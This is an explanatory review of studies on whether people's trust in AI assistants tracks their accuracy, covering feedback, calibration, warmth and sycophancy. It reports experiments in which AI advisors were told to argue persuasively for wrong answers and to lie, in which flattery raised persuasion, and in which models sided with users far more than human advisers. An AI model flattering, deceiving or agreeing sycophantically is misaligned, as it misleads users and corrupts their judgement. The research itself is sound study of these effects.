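The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in ways unrelated to feedback. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the last question much harder for the advisor by choosing the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and having the advisor argue for the wrong answer.

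With feedback, students gave up a correct answer 67% of the time when the advisor against it had a perfect record, and 21% of the time when the advisor had always been wrong. Without feedback, they did so 38% of the time with the perfect advisor and 48% of the time with the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper that feedback itself caused the gap between the two advisors.

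The ratings followed the same pattern. With feedback, students rated the accurate advisor as more reliable and less often wrong. Students without feedback didn't, so they didn't show the awareness of errors seen in the second experiment. They did rate the advisor that was always wrong as less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them. People without feedback may well sense that something is wrong, but they showed it on different questions in each experiment, and it didn't clearly make them less willing to follow the advisor in either one.

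Students who received feedback also found the accurate advisor more likeable, in this experiment and the first one. Users may therefore like an assistant because it turned out to be right, so a correlation between liking an assistant and trusting it is weak evidence that likeability produces trust.

Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a single message claiming that a particular answer was correct, without reasons. These hints persuaded far fewer people (17%, against 42% for conversations), but feedback had much the same effect. With feedback, students adopted the final hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Talking to the advisor made students more likely to follow its advice, but there was no clear sign that it helped them learn whether they should follow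 it.

### How often users get feedback

In ordinary use, people rarely learn promptly and clearly whether an assistant was right. Jones and colleagues give several reasons. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot errors. The consequences of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear, and by then many other things will have influenced the result. Someone who follows an assistant's advice on a job application and gets rejected can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

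Even when users can see the outcome, they may not know what caused it. In one study described in Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026), chatbots working alone gave the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people using the same chatbots got it less than 35% of the time. A user who ends up with the wrong diagnosis could blame the chatbot, but she may have left out a symptom or misread the reply.

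In some tasks, users find out whether the assistant was right. A programmer can run an assistant's code, and someone who asks for directions to a restaurant will learn whether they were correct. If the experiments generalise, these users' trust ratings should reflect accuracy more closely than ratings from people who ask about nutrition or history. A company that averages ratings across all uses would mix both kinds of rating.

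Users would also need a lot of feedback to tell two good assistants apart. The students only had to distinguish an advisor that was always right from one that was always wrong. If one assistant is right 92% of the time and another 85%, a researcher would need about 320 checked answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few users check that many answers, so most can't know from their own experience which assistant is more accurate.

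### Human advisors

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online (average age 37) and paired some of them so that one advised the other. Like the model, the human advisors had to argue for an assigned answer, even if they disagreed with it. Everyone who received advice also received feedback.

| Advisor | Record in the first four conversations | Adopted its final answer | Would follow its advice | How often it was wrong |
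|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Always right | 90% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | Right half the time | 55% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Human | Always right | 51% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Human | Right half the time | 45% | 3.8 | 4.0 |

This time people did distinguish a perfect AI advisor from one that was right half the time, with a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 in the first experiment. It isn't clear why, but the participants were older and had started out confident about the final question, and the model was newer.

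The human advisors got much less credit for being right. Participants noticed that the accurate ones made fewer errors, but this barely affected whether participants would follow their advice. One likely reason is that the humans often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". People therefore seem to judge an advisor by its explanations as well as its record. However, GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long, and the length itself may have impressed participants.

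A general preference for machines doesn't explain the difference. Participants were not told in the instructions whether their advisor was human. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those with a human advisor also thought they were talking to an AI. These people were about as easy to persuade as those who correctly guessed that their advisor was human.

### Trust that starts high

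In the fourth experiment, participants deferred to GPT-5 in 83% of their disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary of GPT-5 at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. The rate for GPT-5 was 90% after four correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance, and 55% after two correct and two wrong answers.

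Another comparison suggests that a perfect record does help a little. The 83% comes mostly from conversations in which GPT-5 argued for the truth, whereas on the final question it did so only half the time. The researchers found a rise from 74% to 90% when they used only first conversations in which the truth of GPT-5's position was random. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and the result was only just significant.

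In the first two experiments, students rated their trust in the advisor that was always wrong at 3.9 without feedback and 2.5 with it. They rated the advisor that was always right at 4.5 without feedback and 4.1 with it. Feedback seems to have reduced trust in the inaccurate advisor without increasing trust in the accurate one, although the students who received feedback and those who didn't took part at different times.

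Nobody has to be especially gullible for this to happen. Suppose a student arrives with experience of ten AI answers, nine of them right, and then learns that $r$ of the advisor's four answers were right. Her estimate of its accuracy is now

$$\frac{9 + r}{10 + 4}$$

She started by estimating that the assistant was right 90% of the time. Four correct answers raise her estimate to only 93%, while two correct and two wrong answers lower it to 79%, and four wrong ones lower it to 64%. Without feedback, she has no reason to change it. These numbers are close to how often students adopted the final answer in the first two experiments (95%, 80% and 61% with feedback, and about 89% without). The close match is partly luck, since the share of people who adopt an answer is not an estimate of accuracy. But someone who already thinks an assistant is nearly always right can lower her estimate much further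 than she can raise it.

A new user's high rating may therefore have little to do with the assistant she is using. She may be rating AI assistants in general, or the last one she used. If she never finds out which answers were wrong, that first impression can last.

### Did flattery help?

The experiments also provide tentative evidence about agreeableness. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against human raters' labels. Flattery, meaning compliments on the participant's intelligence or reasoning, was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

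Flattery may go with persuasion only because advisors compliment people who are already coming round. The researchers therefore looked only at the advisor's first message in conversations that began in disagreement, and adjusted for how the participant had opened. When that message contained flattery, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high. If an advisor normally persuaded 70% of people, that would mean persuading about 85%.

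The researchers did not randomly assign advisors to flatter, so the association may have another cause, such as the kind of participant who attracts compliments. It also concerns persuasion, and they don't report whether flattered participants gave higher trust ratings. Experiments that vary flattery and agreement directly are better evidence on both points.

### How far these results carry

The item that Jones and colleagues call "reliable" measures willingness to follow advice, which in Lee and See's terms is closer to an intention to rely than to trust. Participants rated the advisor only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show how trust changed from one conversation to the next. In the first two experiments, the advisor was right on the fifth question for about half of the students, so by the time of the rating, the "always right" advisor had been right about 90% of the time and the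 "always wrong" one about 10%.

The first three experiments used students at one US university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers and had little reason to care about questions such as whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. People who use an assistant every day for a year may pick up clues that five short conversations don't provide, and they may also grow attached to it.

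The advisor was also unusual because the researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. An ordinary assistant usually isn't instructed to win an argument, so it might back down or express doubt when the user objects, which could make its errors easier to catch. However, defending a false claim sometimes led GPT-4.5 to contradict itself or concede the point, which gave it away. An assistant that is wrong by accident may not show these signs, so its errors could be harder to catch.

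Participants couldn't tell whether an advisor was making honest errors or misleading them on purpose. In the first experiment, students who received feedback thought the advisor that was always wrong was about equally likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). Seeing an assistant fail may therefore reduce moral trust as well as performance trust, even when the errors are honest.

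### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

The billiard-ball question has no consequences for anyone, but a wrong answer about a baby's cough might. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and on this basis the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. (The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.)

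In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions with either the doctor's answer or an AI answer, without knowing which it was. They imagined being the patient and rated the answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Understood it | Trustworthy | Would follow it | Judged it valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.00 | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.48 | 4.06 | 3.85 | 87% |
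| Doctor | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.68 | 81% |

Readers trusted the accurate AI answers only 0.2 points more than the inaccurate ones, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Shekar and colleagues report only one significant difference in trustworthiness, between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers. As with the students who got no feedback, ratings were slightly higher for the more accurate source, but the difference was far too small to protect anyone from inaccurate answers. Readers said they would follow the inaccurate answers about as readily as the doctors'.

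Clarity may explain part of this, because readers who can't judge the medicine can still judge whether the explanation makes sense. Readers found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hastily typed, and the ratings for trustworthiness followed the same order as those for understanding.

GPT-3 is several generations behind current assistants, which would probably give fewer bad answers to these questions, but the remaining bad answers wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot. The participants were also reading about strangers' problems and couldn't ask follow-up questions. A worried patient might read more carefully or be more eager for reassurance.

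The accuracy labels are open to question. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors', while six other physicians who didn't know found no significant difference. Three of the four physicians who assigned the original labels were in the group that knew. Some "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggests, and the lay readers who trusted them may have been less mistaken than they appear.

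## Do confidence, warmth and stated limits bring trust closer to accuracy?

The readers who trusted inaccurate medical answers may have judged them by their clarity. Users who can't check an answer may also judge it by its detail, confidence or warmth. This is reasonable if correct answers tend to have more of these features, as they often do when people give them. For example, a colleague who says "Thursday, I think, but check" is probably wrong more often than one who just says "Thursday".

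Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and it says "I'm not sure" in half of its wrong answers but only a fifth of its correct ones. Then 48% of the answers with this warning are correct, compared with 79% of those without it. A user who checks only the answers with the warning checks 29 in every 100 and catches half of the errors. But if the assistant adds the warning at random, both kinds of answer are correct 70% of the time, and she gains nothing by trusting one kind less.

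An assistant's warm tone usually accompanies every answer, so it can't help a user find the wrong ones, although it may make her trust all of them more. A general notice that the assistant makes mistakes won't help her choose which answers to check either, but it could bring her average trust closer to the assistant's accuracy if she trusts it too much.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

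When a language model picks one of four options, researchers can read off its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to that option. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's internal confidence with users' confidence, measured by asking people for the probability that each answer was correct.

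Their first measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the distance between each group's confidence and its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $m$, with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$. The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

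$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The two gaps compare users with the model:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{user}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{model}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{user}}$$

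For example, take ten answers, six of them correct:

| Whose confidence | Confidence | Number of answers | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Model | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| User | 90% | 6 | 4 |
| User | 70% | 4 | 2 |

The model's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its calibration error is 0. The user's calibration error is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.50| = 0.22. The calibration gap is the difference between the two errors, so it is also 0.22.

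There are 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The model's confidence was higher for the correct answer in 12 pairs and tied in 10, which gives an AUC of 17/24, or 0.71. The user's confidence was higher for the correct answer in 8 pairs and tied in 12, which gives 14/24, or 0.58. The discrimination gap is about 0.13.

If the user now reads a warning and lowers all her ratings by 20 points, she becomes much better calibrated, with a calibration error of only 0.02, but her AUC stays at 0.58, which means she is no better at spotting errors.

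### What users make of default explanations

Steyvers and colleagues ran two main experiments with 301 US adults, who each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level. The small "mini" version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions in a few words. In the first experiment, 122 people read each model's answer with its default explanation:

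| Model | Accuracy on the selected questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users did only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. Users were also worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because users overestimated the answers' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, users' calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

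The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. The researchers spread the questions across the range of internal confidence, so there were more low-confidence answers than usual. Users who expected the accuracy they were used to would have overestimated these answers. But that doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so disagreeing did not make them more accurate.

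All three models are several generations old. Current assistants would get more of these questions right, and their default explanations may express doubt differently, so the gaps may have grown or shrunk. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

### Length and stated confidence

In the second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, using a long explanation, a short one, or a statement with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

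Users' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. But longer explanations didn't help them distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. This supports the suspicion that, in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded more people than the human advisors did partly because its messages were much longer.

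The models had to express all three levels of certainty for the same answers, so the wording did not reflect their internal confidence. Users still responded to it strongly. They were right in general to take "I am not sure" as a warning, but here it gave them no information about whether an answer was correct.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They used only the ratings where the two already matched, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models than with the default explanations. The evidence for better discrimination was very strong for the two OpenAI models and moderate for PaLM 2.

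This was a simulation using existing ratings, so nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, or might stop noticing them.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in this subset. They could see which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. Knowing which answers are doubtful is more useful to someone who can look them up or ask an expert.

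### How much the model's own confidence can help

Even a user who could read a model's internal confidence perfectly would miss some errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well confidence separates correct from wrong factual answers and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers also withholds more than half of its correct ones. An assistant that expressed doubt about nearly all of its errors would probably do the same for many correct answers.

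Models' confidence in their own answers may also be too high. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were better calibrated when judging answers supplied by the user than when judging their own. Matching an assistant's wording to its confidence would pass this overconfidence on to the user. The result also suggests that sycophancy isn't the main influence on a model's confidence, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answers than in its own.

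Steyvers and colleagues had suggested a similar reason why default explanations sound so sure. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever text makes that answer look most likely. They also raise the possibility that training on people's preferences rewards convincing explanations.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Explanations might still help if they made weak answers look weak. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation with DeepSeek R1, a newer model that generates a long reasoning trace before it answers. Their study is related to Steyvers and colleagues' experiments but does not replicate them.

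Participants were high-school graduates who judged eight answers to Indian engineering entrance exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were correct and four wrong. The questions were too hard for most of the participants to solve, but they knew enough to follow an explanation, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of five groups, with 25 people per group, saw something different alongside the question. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy that Palod and colleagues report:

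| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Adding an argument for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether the answer was correct or wrong. Arguments for and against the answer were the only addition that clearly led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format genuinely helped people tell the two apart.

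These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The full reasoning trace led to equally accurate judgements overall, and it raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points but of wrong ones by only 2. Each acceptance rate also comes from about 100 judgements, so the 6-point drop in wrong answers accepted after two-sided arguments could easily be chance. Still, the format is promising because an argument against an answer can point to a real mistake only when the answer is wrong.

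Showing sources may have a larger effect. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

### Calibrated forecasts and a direct question about trust

People might find an assistant's confidence easier to use if it gave a percentage instead of saying "I'm fairly sure". Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with systems that predict rain or loan repayment, not with conversational assistants. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each loan, and could revise their rating after seeing the system's prediction.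 Everyone judged 20 cases, saw the real outcome of each, and then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

The researchers compared a neural network's original probabilities with a calibrated version. Calibration reduced the average error from about 9 percentage points to 1 for rain and from 6 to 1 for loans. They also tested a correction for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a model of how people make choices under risk, a stated probability $p$ feels like

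$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With the value Nizri and colleagues used for US participants ($\gamma$ = 0.71), a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 5% feels like about 11%. Their correction reverses this distortion by displaying roughly 90% when the true probability is about 80%, so that the displayed number feels like 80%.

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. In both experiments, decisions followed the predictions more closely with the added correction than with either the original or the calibrated probabilities. Yet trust ratings did not differ significantly between any of these versions. People gave the lowest ratings to a control version with random outcomes.

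The unchanged ratings are consistent with trust that follows accuracy, because calibration left the share of correct predictions almost the same, at about 80%. An average error of 9 percentage points would also be hard to notice in 20 forecasts. With only 30 to 35 people per version, the experiments could have missed a modest change in trust.

The effect on decisions also doesn't prove that people privately trusted the corrected system more. The correction pushes most probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and people may simply act more decisively on a forecast of 90% than on one of 80%. The control version displayed similar numbers, and its forecasts were less closely linked to users' decisions. But those users also saw that the forecasts were useless, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from the more extreme numbers.

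Nizri and colleagues describe other research that also found different effects on trust and decisions. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, showing confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but wasn't enough to improve their joint decisions with the system. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that making a system look more confident than it was could improve people's final decisions. Exaggerating confidence can help when people would otherwise give good advice too little weight, but it would do harm if they already trusted the system too much.

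### A warm chatbot

Warmth is an even weaker guide to accuracy than a confidence score, because a friendly assistant is friendly whether or not it is right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested a warm and a neutral chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1, with 199 participants. Each participant answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot's initial answer was correct for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

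The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one, but it began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. Participants rated its warmth 5.7 out of 7, against 4.8 for the neutral chatbot. Both scores were above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (p = .030). At those odds, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. When the chatbot was right, the odds were 1.9 times as high with the warm version, just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

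The two effects are nearly the same size, so although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, a more natural reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to accept any answer. This is uncertain, because the effect over all six questions was smaller and not significant (p = .077). Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept their answers, whether correct or wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with 1.7 times the odds of accepting a correct answer and twice the odds of accepting a wrong one. Trust had no significant relationship with participants' overall accuracy.

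After the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI chatbots in general. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the task, but some may have lowered their ratings after noticing the chatbot make an error. The study also tests only whether the warm chatbot increased reliance, not whether it raised trust.

Earlier findings on warmth are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and a 2025 study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial advisor more even though its advice was worse.

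Participants' suspicion, like their trust, did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer in either case. Knowledge of AI was more useful, since participants familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

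Participants didn't check wrong answers more often than correct ones. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never visited one. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit one, and the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference.

Some of the questions had debatable answers. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, although they acknowledge that sources disagree. A participant who accepted the chatbot's "wrong" answer after reading about Estonia wasn't necessarily being careless.

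### Showing users what can go wrong

Developers could also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with another system that isn't a conversational assistant, an image classifier that predicts whether a skin lesion is melanoma. XAI is explainable AI, which shows users something about how a system reached its output. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions each. With each image, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

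Five groups saw different introductions. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six benchmarks, such as the classifier's accuracy on the cases the participant saw. For the first two ratings combined, calibration differed between the group that saw the demonstration and the group that saw no examples on three of the benchmarks. For estimated accuracy, it differed on four. After adjusting for differences between participants, such as their general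 tendency to trust, the demonstration had no significant effect on scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end.

Ventura and colleagues take this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best. But the effect was small. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well participants calibrated their trust in individual predictions, compared with about 31% for the set of cases they saw.

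They interpret the second figure as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But part of that figure results from how calibration is measured, since someone who rated every prediction at 70 would look well calibrated on a set with 70% accuracy and overconfident on one with 50%. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants were never told whether each lesion was really a melanoma. The study also compared ratings with the classifier's overall performance, so it can't show whether the demonstration helped anyone tell correct predictions from wrong ones. There is little reason to expect that it would, because knowing that small changes to an image can mislead the classifier is a reason to trust it less overall but doesn't reveal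 which of the 15 predictions are wrong. All participants saw the reliability score, which was meant to help them identify the wrong predictions.

Participants hardly distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its perceived trustworthiness and its estimated accuracy. Trust correlated at .87 with estimated accuracy and at .93 with perceived trustworthiness. Researchers treat trust and trustworthiness as different things, but these two ratings shared about 86% of their variation.

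Some of the overlap probably comes from people answering three similar questions in a row on the same kind of slider. The overlap might also mean that people who rate their trust in a single prediction are mostly estimating whether it is correct. If so, their ratings are about accuracy, even when their estimates are poor. But a skin classifier doesn't talk to its users, praise them or take their side, so they have few reasons other than accuracy to trust it.

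## Do people trust an assistant more when it takes their side?

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she was wrong to leave her brother off the guest list for a party. No answer is provably right, so she can't check whether the assistant is correct and may judge it by whether it takes her side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people trust an assistant more when it takes their side in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint of the same title covered two of the experiments, with 1,604 people.

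The researchers first checked how often existing assistants take the user's side. When 11 language models answered open-ended questions about personal matters, they endorsed the user's actions in an average of 87% of the replies that took a clear position, more than twice the 39% for human advisers. The researchers left out replies without a clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. The article's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", seems to be a difference in percentage points.

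The models also judged 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

### Imagined and real quarrels

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four quarrels from the forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. In one, the poster announces at his brother's house at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In all four quarrels, the forum's top comment had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Participants then read an AI reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or disapproved of it, as the forum had.

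In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to take either the user's side or the opposite view.

Participants rated performance trust and moral trust from 0 to 7 on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, and everything else from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the approving assistant than with the disapproving one:

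| Rating | Imagined quarrels | Participants' own quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.27 (6%) | +0.43 (8%) |
| Moral trust | +0.29 (6%) | +0.45 (9%) |
| Quality of the response | +0.42 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.54 (13%) | +0.61 (13%) |
| Was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

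Approval raised trust, but not by much. In the live experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for the increase were 0.23 to 0.62 points for performance trust and 0.22 to 0.68 points for moral trust. The widths of these intervals imply that each increase was about 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen user of the approving assistant would give a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen user of the other assistant about 58% of the time.

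The disapproving assistant also scored surprisingly high. After eight rounds of hearing that they had behaved badly, people still rated it about 5.3 out of 7 for performance trust and 5.2 for moral trust.

Approval changed participants' opinions of themselves more than their opinions of the assistant. In the live experiment, it raised their belief that they had been in the right by about a point, more than twice its effect on either kind of trust. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrels, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. A developer who looked only at trust ratings would see a small improvement and miss the larger change in what users thought and intended.

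The live results are less certain after adjusting for participants' traits. The effect of approval falls to about 0.3 points for both kinds of trust, though it remains significant. A one-point difference in general attitude to AI went with a slightly larger difference in trust, about 0.4 points. But participants reported these attitudes after the conversation. If a disapproving assistant worsened some participants' attitudes to AI in general, the adjustment removes part of approval's effect on trust.

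### Friendly criticism

The averages for the imagined quarrels combine two styles of reply that produced very different results. Half the participants read neutral, machine-like replies, and the other half read friendlier versions that began with phrases like "Hey there".

Cheng and colleagues report that approval raised performance trust by 0.47 points and moral trust by 0.61. These coefficients come from a regression that also contains the interaction between approval and style, so they appear to apply only to the machine-like replies. Adding the interaction gives the effect of approval in the friendly style, and the mean of the two effects comes out very close to the averages in the table above. Using the coefficients in the preprint, the effects are:

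| Effect of approval on | Machine-like style | Friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |

When replies were friendly, taking the user's side made almost no difference to trust. The friendly style raised performance trust by 0.16 points and moral trust by 0.41 points for disapproving replies, and lowered both by 0.22 points for approving ones.

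People may have distrusted the machine-like reply about the pregnancy because it was harsh, and not simply because it disagreed with the poster. It tells him "Your actions were poorly thought out" and suggests that such insensitivity may be why the sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The friendly reply also says he was wrong, but it presents this as honesty between friends and ends by assuring him that he'll handle things better next time.

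The evidence for this is moderate. The interaction was significant for moral trust but not for performance trust, so the contrast in performance trust could be due to chance. Friendly approval also changed participants' judgement of whether they had been in the right, with no detectable difference from machine-like approval, even though it hardly raised their trust.

### When the adviser is supposedly human

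The third experiment, which was not in the preprint, reused the machine-like replies. The researchers told some of its 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Approval raised both performance trust and moral trust by 0.68 points, so the result for machine-like replies replicated in a new sample.

A label that led participants to believe a person had written the reply raised performance trust by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09, although the text was identical. For moral trust, who participants thought had written the reply made a bigger difference than whether it took their side.

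But the participants who thought they were reading an AI's reply were just as easily convinced that they had been in the right. Liu and colleagues found a similar result with their "Chinese" label. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may lower their trust ratings without making them more careful with the advice.

### Approval compared with condemnation

These experiments don't clearly show that flattery earns trust. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described the alternatives to the sycophantic models as ones that "gave it to them straight". That description fits the imagined quarrels, where the disapproving reply followed the forum's verdict, but not the live experiment.

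In that study, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathic. Each assistant had to give its assigned judgment whether the user had behaved terribly or done nothing wrong.

The study also had no independent judgment of who was right in each conflict. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable arguments could support either side, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Some participants had presumably behaved reasonably. An assistant that told them so was correct rather than sycophantic, and they were right to trust it more than one that unfairly condemned them.

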